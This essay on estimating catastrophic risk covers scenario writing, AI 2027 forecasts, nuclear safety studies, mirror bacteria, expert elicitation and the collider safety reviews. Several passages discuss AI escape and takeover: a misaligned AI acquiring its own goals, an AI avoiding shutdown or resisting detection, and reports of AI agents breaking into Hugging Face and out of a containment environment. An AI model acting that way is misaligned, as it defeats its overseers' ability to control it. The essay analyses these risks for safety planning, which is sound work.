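The formal model sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has yet imagined. A useful new story moves an event out of the last group. Each kind of catastrophe has a frequency λ, the average number of times it happens per year, and an average severity ξ, the loss each time. The expected loss per year is

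λ × ξ.

If people have seen a disaster happen *N* times in *T* years, they can estimate λ as *N*/*T* and ξ as the average loss. Imagined disasters have no such record, so the underwriters have to judge both numbers. Adding up λξ for all the observed and imagined disasters gives the total risk that anyone can estimate. This total leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, however many rounds the groups complete.

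The model also shows what people lose by relying on history alone. Suppose an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically would still think of a particular danger with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

If a disaster happens once in 200 years on average and costs $400 billion (the figures are invented), the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it will on average leave out $1.5 billion of that. The analyst will also tend to underestimate how much losses vary from year to year.

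The writers and underwriters stay separate so that the underwriters can doubt the stories. A writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe vivid will struggle to judge that it will almost certainly never happen. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can assign even a terrifying story a frequency close to zero. *Dark Speculation* considers what would happen if estimates inflated by anxiety pushed the total past the point at which a regulator bans a technology. Keeping the groups separate works only if the underwriters' scepticism corrects more error than the stories introduce, and the model assumes that they have that skill.

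*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* put numbers on five catastrophe stories set in 2075. The same project devised the stories, turned them into 19 economic and social indicators, and set the size of the shocks, defining a "high" impact as a 50% change in a growth rate. The simulated world recovered from any single catastrophe within 25 years. When three to five happened at once, with an assumed "modest" tendency to make each other worse, it was on a path towards extinction. That last result depends heavily on the assumed interaction, which no outside group had estimated. The study itself cites a complaint that scenario methods are in a state of "methodological chaos".

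The best precedent for the procedure in *Dark Speculation* is a US Treasury programme in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. The scenario of a car bomb in Atlanta, for example, specifies the street corner, the hour, the explosive and the wind. Insurers then estimate the resulting property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. This covers only half of the procedure, because insurers do not have to estimate how likely the attack is, which is often the harder question for a new technology.

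The procedure may be more valuable for the interventions it suggests than for its totals. In another of its stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. Somebody could act at each stage. The AI company could watch for such requests, security agencies could check laboratories for the ingredients, and the transit authority could warn passengers. All three measures would also help against many other attacks.

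*Dark Speculation* admits several weaknesses. Its equations treat disasters as independent, although one successful attack often leads to others and a power grid failure can cause other systems to fail. Scenario writers may keep inventing variations on what they already know. A hostile AI that learned which scenarios people had prepared for could pick a different one. The proposed remedy is to keep some scenarios secret, but then fewer people can find mistakes in them.

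### *AI 2027* and what happened next

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario detailed enough to check. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, with people playing companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps using an AI that shows signs of misalignment and races on, and in the other it stops using that AI and slows down.

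Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but also called the story one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance, were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything was 2028. The distinction was easy to miss because the story's title gave only one date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, written by members of the same team, lists several newspapers that reported the scenario as a confident prediction of 2027, or announced a large delay after comparing the old mode with a new median.

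The team graded the scenario's opening chapters in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, as predicted, and were already changing how programmers worked. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion for the leading company. By mid-2025, the best model scored 74.5% on a standard test of fixing software bugs, below the predicted 85%. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind.

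By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had turned out very close to what happened. In the next chapter, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, but there was no sign of that.

Kokotajlo had meanwhile revised his forecasts in both directions. By January 2026 he had moved his median for AI that outperforms top experts from 2028 to the end of 2030. In April he moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The most recent revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues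 (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

This record is mildly encouraging for scenario analysis. The forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the team's models before publication, expected slower progress and found the story far-fetched. A year later, they thought many of its specific predictions were close to reality. But the team graded its own work, and some of the correct predictions were easy because they extended trends that were already visible. No grade yet covers the part of the story most relevant to catastrophe, in which the AI acquires its own goals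 and acts on them.

The revisions also show that planners should not rely much on the date. A government that had relied on the January median would have planned for the end of 2030, and ten months later the same forecasters were telling it to prepare for 2027. The scenario was more useful for showing what preparations would be needed. For example, it described AI agents as capable hackers. In February 2026 the graders were still unsure how well AI could hack without human help, and five months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A company that had planned for such agents would have had reason to secure its test environments, whatever year it expected them to arrive.

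### Three analyses that came before the first trial

Physicists faced an extreme version of the problem in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released would heat the surrounding air and might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Hans Bethe worked through the problem and concluded that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Hot air loses energy as radiation, so a fire can spread only if fusion supplies heat faster than radiation carries it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, the year after the first test. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But they wrote that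 the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

On 1 March 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. They assumed that the more plentiful lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but it also produced tritium when very fast neutrons struck it.

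Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans took about two days to begin evacuating the people of Rongelap. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September. The physicists discovered what they had overlooked and corrected their calculations, but if the ignition analysis had contained the same kind of mistake, nobody would have survived to correct it.

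Ruling out ignition required less precision than predicting Bravo's yield. Physicists had to show only that one quantity stayed below another, and they could build in a margin for error. For the yield, they needed an accurate number and a complete list of the reactions that contributed to it. Before a first trial, a calculated limit is therefore more trustworthy than an exact prediction. Even a limit can be wrong if the analysts have left out a process altogether, which is one form of what risk researchers call model error.

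Scenario analysis led people to give up trying to create mirror-image bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought creating mirror bacteria was probably at least ten years away, so they reasoned from what biologists already know. Immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. The viruses that infect bacteria and many of the organisms that eat them would have similar trouble. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so the bacterium could probably find enough to live on. It might then spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

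The scientists considered whether a laboratory could make the organism safe, for example by engineering it to need an artificial nutrient. They doubted that such safeguards would be reliable, because of human error, deliberate misuse and the chance that the bacterium would evolve. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. Several of them had been working towards mirror life and stopped.

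In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the warning, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Much of the debate shifted to which research should be restricted. Single mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce and might make long-lasting drugs, so few people want to ban them. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, is a harder case because it would help both drug makers and anyone trying to build a mirror cell. Some researchers in the field thought the danger too remote to justify restricting useful work. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, complained that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

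Mirror bacteria were a favourable case for scenario analysis. The scientists could describe the danger in terms of known biology, the benefits of the whole organism looked modest, and no large industry depended on building it. None of these conditions holds for advanced AI. Still, the case counters Wildavsky's complaint that theory without experience only generates endless conceivable harms. The scientists used theory to identify one harm, explain how it would happen and separate the dangerous product from most of the useful ones.

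### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

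The effect is worse in a longer story. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks likely, but the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-writers tried to choose the most likely course for the main events but then had to fill in specifics that were each improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. A reader who found the story gripping might easily think it more likely.

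The usual reply is that a disaster may have many routes. If there are twenty independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

Someone who examined the routes one at a time could dismiss each as unlikely even if their combined risk was close to 50%.

This depends on the word "independent", and the routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe are probably not independent. Suppose all twenty require an AI with harmful goals, and there is a 10% chance that anyone builds one. If somebody does, each route has a 30% chance of working. Each route then still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of disaster is

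0.10 × (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

Twenty routes to catastrophe, described separately, look the same whether they are independent or share a requirement, so an analyst has to check what they have in common before adding them up. If all twenty require an AI with harmful goals, the analyst also learns where to concentrate, since making sure that nobody builds such an AI would close them all.

Writers can also inflate the total risk by counting one danger several times. If an analyst has already counted an attack on any large American city, adding separate scenarios for a bomb in Atlanta and the same bomb in Chicago adds little to the risk. The exact bombing the Treasury described, on that corner at eleven in the morning, has practically no chance of happening. Its details let insurers calculate the damage, but an underwriter has to estimate the frequency from the whole class of similar attacks.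 A scenario team should therefore say which class each scenario represents.

### Dangers nobody can describe

Asking for more detail has another drawback when the danger comes from something cleverer than the person writing the scenario. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) identifies three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to give strong evidence for or against the risk. He returned to them in his 2024 essay on wise optimism.

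If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it takes no superhuman intelligence. A sceptic can therefore answer any concrete scenario by saying that the danger comes from the weapon or the virus, and that society should guard against those. If the believer replies that a superintelligence would find something nobody has thought of, the sceptic can fairly say that this is no argument. Nielsen adds that a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so nobody would see whether it was correct. Sensible people are also reluctant to publish a workable plan for killing everyone, even though that would be the most direct way to convince others.

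The warning about mirror bacteria shows that the last two problems can be manageable. If the warning succeeds, nobody will learn by experience whether the bacteria would have been as deadly as the scientists feared. But other biologists can still check the reasoning about immune systems and nutrients, much as physicists checked the calculation about nitrogen. The scientists also explained why the bacteria would be dangerous without explaining how to build them.

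The first paradox is harder to overcome. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, who said the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Nothing in that experience gave him reason to think that two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. Someone in 1900 who tried to write every scenario in which a city is destroyed would also have missed the bomb, because nobody yet knew the physics.

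For AI, this means that the number of routes people can describe is at best a lower limit on the number that exist. If an analyst found that every described route was blocked, this would show only that the AI could not win in the ways people had thought of. That would be reassuring about a model roughly as capable as the people who listed the routes. It would be less reassuring about a far more capable model, and very little reassurance if the model had read the list.

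The argument does not show that hidden routes are likely to exist. Intelligence cannot overcome every physical limit, and some problems may have no clever solution for a superintelligence to find. Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover cheap recipes for mass destruction one day, but he presents this as an opinion and doubts that a short argument could establish it. He suspects that a person's view depends largely on their training, since physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of how much about the physical world might still be undiscovered.

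Planners can prepare for some unknown routes to catastrophe by concentrating on what nearly all of them would need. An AI that intended to harm people by some unimaginable method would still have to run on computers, and would probably have to communicate with the outside world and avoid being switched off. A company can prepare defences at those points without knowing the method. It can also check each point for an overlooked assumption like the one that spoiled the prediction for Castle Bravo. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an environment that the company had built and tested to contain them, so even these shared points need more than one layer of defence.

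## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

A company that has found twenty ways its AI could cause harm still has to decide which ones to spend money addressing, and whether to build the AI at all. Both decisions depend on how likely the harm is. An event that has never happened has no past cases to count, so its probability has to be a degree of belief. Many people doubt that putting a number on such a belief is meaningful, and the classic answer starts with betting.

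### Why a degree of belief can be a number

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the odds at which the believer would bet on it. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if a new type of reactor melts down within ten years. If Ann would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket for $5, her degree of belief in a meltdown is 5%.

Ann's prices also have to be consistent with each other, as Ramsey saw and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed independently. Say she would also pay $98 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is no meltdown. Someone can sell her both tickets for $103. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses $3 whether or not there is a meltdown. If she priced the second ticket at $90 instead, the other person could buy both from her for $95 and be certain to make $5. She avoids a certain loss only if her two prices add up to $100. Philosophers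 call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Similar bets can exploit someone whose prices break the other rules of probability, so anyone who cannot be exploited in this way has degrees of belief that obey those rules.

Bets are an awkward way to measure beliefs about extinction, because nobody would survive to collect the winnings. The American statistician Leonard Savage avoided this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by starting from choices in general. He set out conditions that a consistent person's preferences should meet. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If two options lead to the same result when it rains, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they had given every event a probability and every outcome a value, and picked the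 option with the highest expected value.

Consistency does not make a belief accurate. Ann could be consistent while putting the chance of a meltdown at 5% or at 95%. Some philosophers also reject Savage's conditions, because many sensible people prefer known odds to unknown odds in ways that violate those conditions. These philosophers would let Ann give a range, such as 1% to 10%. The theory shows that a degree of belief can be a meaningful number, but the accuracy of that number depends on Ann's evidence.

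The practical argument needs no theorem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that when doing nothing is simply one of the options, people have to work with experts' rough judgements, because they have nothing better and cannot avoid choosing. Whatever they choose, they treat the risk as being above or below some level. Take the invented organism that would save 1,000 lives if it behaves and cost 200,000 if it does not. The two sides balance when

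(1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 200,000, so p = 1,000 / 201,000 ≈ 0.5%.

A developer who releases the organism to save lives is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and a regulator who blocks it, also to save lives, is acting as if the risk were above that, though either may insist that the risk is unknowable. If they write down their estimates, other people can at least ask for the reasons and check the estimates later.

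### Dividing a reactor accident into parts

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely a reactor disaster was. Some refused to answer because they thought a number would encourage the belief that anyone could know it. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a contractor tried again in the 1960s and put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission blamed much of the error on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which several parts fail for the same reason.

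The commission started a much larger study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. About 60 people worked on it for three years. The study is usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

Engineers had no record of meltdowns to count, but they did have records of component failures, such as broken pumps. Rasmussen's team therefore divided each possible accident into smaller events. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

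A small invented example shows both the attraction of the method and its main danger. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Two emergency pumps then have to fail before the core melts, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of a meltdown by this route is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million a year.

If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a technician has serviced both pumps wrongly, the chance that both fail rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and the meltdown becomes eleven times as likely. An analyst who overlooked this possibility would underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven, even with perfect data on every pump.

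The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) added up the probabilities of the different routes to a core melt and estimated one melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. With the 100 American reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a melt each year. According to the study, most meltdowns would probably kill nobody nearby, and the chance of one that killed 1,000 people or more was one in 100 million per reactor per year. The study conceded that there was "no way of proving" it had covered every accident sequence that mattered, but considered a serious omission unlikely.

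Critics attacked the report so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor safety, appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The committee praised the fault trees and event trees. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the report had greatly understated their uncertainty. The data were often sparse, and nobody knew how to quantify common-cause failures. According to Bartel, the committee also found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The worst part was the summary, which compared reactors favourably with everyday dangers and left out most of the uncertainty.

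In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. In the same policy statement (circulated by Stephen Lewis, 1979), it still supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

The accident at Three Mile Island came two months later. A valve stuck open and cooling water leaked away. Operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Regulators had mostly prepared for large pipe breaks, whereas WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. It had also predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm to people nearby, and at Three Mile Island very little radiation escaped. But the report had not predicted this sequence of mistakes, and it had studied a different make of reactor.

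The accident is also weak evidence about the study's main estimate, one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years when the report came out, and probably for a little over 400 by the time of the accident. The chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years was about 2% if that estimate was right and about 18% if the rate was one in 2,000, so the accident was nine times as likely at the higher rate. But Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, still considers the study's frequencies more or less right. An NRC study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, found reactors somewhat safer than WASH-1400 had.

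The study was most useful for finding weak points. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas Wellock writes that risk assessment recovered once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology. Engineers could then use it to make reactors safer.

### The same method for AI

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to do something similar in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They complain that companies mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. A high score on a hacking test does not show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how much damage they will do. Touzet and colleagues want developers to trace each route from the source of the danger to the harm, then estimate its likelihood and severity.

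Their organisation, SaferAI, has built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks carried out with help from AI. In outline,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups make 20 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $30 million. The real models also split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so that defenders can see where attackers are most likely to fail.

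Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario. They judged, for example, how likely an attacker was to complete a given step using an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team tried using language models for the other scenarios. The models' probabilities roughly matched the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower.

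One objection to dividing up the problem is that experts might do better if they were given a description of the AI and asked how much damage it would cause. Rasmussen's team gained a lot from dividing up the problem because engineers had failure records for many of the parts. In the cyberattack models, many of the parts are guesses, so multiplying them produces another guess. Dividing up the problem does still let a critic accept three of the numbers and dispute the fourth, which is hard to do with a single overall guess.

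All nine models also begin with a human attacker, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had none. Better estimates of the models' inputs could not have revealed that danger, because it needed a separate scenario.

For the risk that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use a much simpler division. They describe four ways to survive. Scientists may never manage to build an AI that is powerful enough. Humanity may ban it. The AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy people, or people may reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals. Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure:

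| Chance that each safeguard works | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% |
| 10% | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to rule out a serious risk has to be very confident in at least some of these safeguards. The range from 0.01% to 66% also shows that the structure does little to narrow the estimate without good inputs.

Each probability has to be estimated as if the earlier safeguards had already failed, which is easy to forget. Detecting and disabling a dangerous AI might work 80% of the time overall but only 40% of the time against an AI whose goals conflict with ours, since that AI has a reason to resist. An analyst who used the 80% figure would put the chance of failure at 20% instead of 60%, making the final risk estimate three times too low.

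### Choosing and testing the experts

If an analyst asks a group of experts to estimate a probability, most of them may follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. Formal expert elicitation tries to prevent this. The analyst defines the event so precisely that everyone would agree afterwards whether it had happened. Each expert then gives an estimate privately, the group discusses the differences, and everyone can revise their estimates. SaferAI's panel worked this way.

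Some experts are also much better than others at judging how much they know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked for many years at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test this by adding questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high figures. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 5% chance of exceeding the high one, and an even chance of falling above or below the middle one.

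Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore see about one answer fall below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly as the real one through bad luck:

| Expert | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
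| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | about 0.000001 |

Carl's ranges are far too narrow, since more than half the answers fall outside them. An expert could avoid this by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards precision. The result is the expert's weight, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. If Ana and Ben are equally precise, Ana's opinion counts ten times as much as Ben's, and Carl's barely counts.

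Panels weighted this way have usually done better than simple averages on further questions with known answers. But test questions that resemble an unprecedented catastrophe are hard to find. Someone who can predict next year's AI test scores has shown some skill, but may have no special insight into whether an AI would try to seize power.

The estimate also depends on whom the analyst asks. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated it. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman observed that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

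Both groups knew that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That would happen 79% of the time if the risk was one in 100 and almost always if it was one in 100,000, so the record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. The loss of the 25th flight was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' estimate of one in 100 as under the estimate of one in 100,000. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

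*Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the engineers had no large set of trials to go on either. But they had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and some of them had argued against launching *Challenger* in the cold. Managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable because the shuttles kept coming back. A survey of only the managers, however carefully designed, would have produced an estimate that was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

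### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Experts can sometimes calculate a very small probability from theory. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why people should not simply accept such a figure. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound.

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

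P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Now give the argument a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and suppose that the risk would then be one in 1,000:

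P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill. Mistakes can also occur in the model, as with the overlooked lithium reaction in Castle Bravo, or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was about a hundred times too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

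It is much harder to estimate how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests returning to whatever one would have believed without the argument. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe, for example, does not mean that the bridge will probably fall down. Using this earlier belief can change the answer enormously. If the catastrophe would have seemed a one-in-a-million chance before anyone did the calculation, the second term is 0.001 × 0.000001, or one in a billion, and the total is only two in a billion.

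Ord and colleagues accept that an error could just as easily make an ordinary probability look too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also argue that their method would not forbid everything. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, for example, so they consider it just as likely that the world would end because someone did not drop it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

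They apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is correct, and a 10% chance that the true probability is one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

The same correction matters for very optimistic estimates about AI. Take the 0.01% in the table above. If there is a 10% chance that the four-step division leaves out something important, and the risk would then be 5%, the total is

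0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%,

or about 50 times as high. An estimate of 10% would hardly move. The correction also works in reverse, so someone who is 99.9% sure of disaster should become less sure after allowing for mistakes in their own argument.

### The collider reviews

Particle colliders were the first serious test of this reasoning. In 1999 some people worried that RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that theory alone was enough to exclude the danger. It added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

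The reviewers used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk, and these limits varied with their assumptions. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they had described one limit, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised the remark, the reviewers withdrew it and relied more on their theoretical case, but Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval for the experiment.

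Kent said that these upper limits were not estimates of the risk. He objected that physicists who wanted to run the experiment had also decided what risk was acceptable. He argued, by comparison with the rules for radiation, that the acceptable risk of destroying the Earth should be no higher than about one in a million billion a year, even without counting future generations. He wanted people to agree on a limit before anyone had an experiment waiting to start.

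A second RHIC analysis put the risk below two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible when the Earth is at stake.

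The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the same question in 2008, this time mainly about microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Natural trials like these are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, the Sun's survival would put the risk from one LHC programme below about three in a billion.

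The rule applies only if the natural trials resemble the artificial ones, and they differ in one important way. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and that these stars have survived too. The researchers concluded that black holes from the LHC presented "no conceivable danger".

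*The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the previous official review, in 2003, had relied on a different argument, that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed this evaporation. The change made the case stronger, though it can look suspicious. The analysis behind the 2008 review gave three arguments: black holes would evaporate, any that did not would keep an electric charge and so stop inside ordinary planets and stars, and the survival of dense stars ruled out the rest. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If one misunderstanding of physics could defeat all of them, the chance might be close to 1%. The evidence from dense stars helps because it depends less on untested theory about black holes.

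Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it was enough. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the risk was that low without further argument.

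That further argument seems easier to make than they suggest. Even if the review contained a mistake, the collider would still have to produce black holes that did not evaporate, lost their charge and grew quickly, and there was little reason to expect any of this. A physicist could reasonably put the chance far below 0.15%, but could not reasonably put the total risk below one in 10⁴⁰, because nobody can be that sure of any argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes the 10⁴⁰ figure to one of the LHC reviewers, speaking at a conference in Oxford.

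### Combining estimates that disagree

Even after elicitation and corrections for error, experts may disagree by a factor of hundreds. Five of them might put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by five:

(0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 10 + 50) / 5 ≈ 12.3%.

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root:

(0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 10 × 50)^(1/5) = 25^(1/5) ≈ 1.9%.

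A government that stops projects at a 5% risk would stop this one based on the first estimate and allow it based on the second, even though the evidence is the same.

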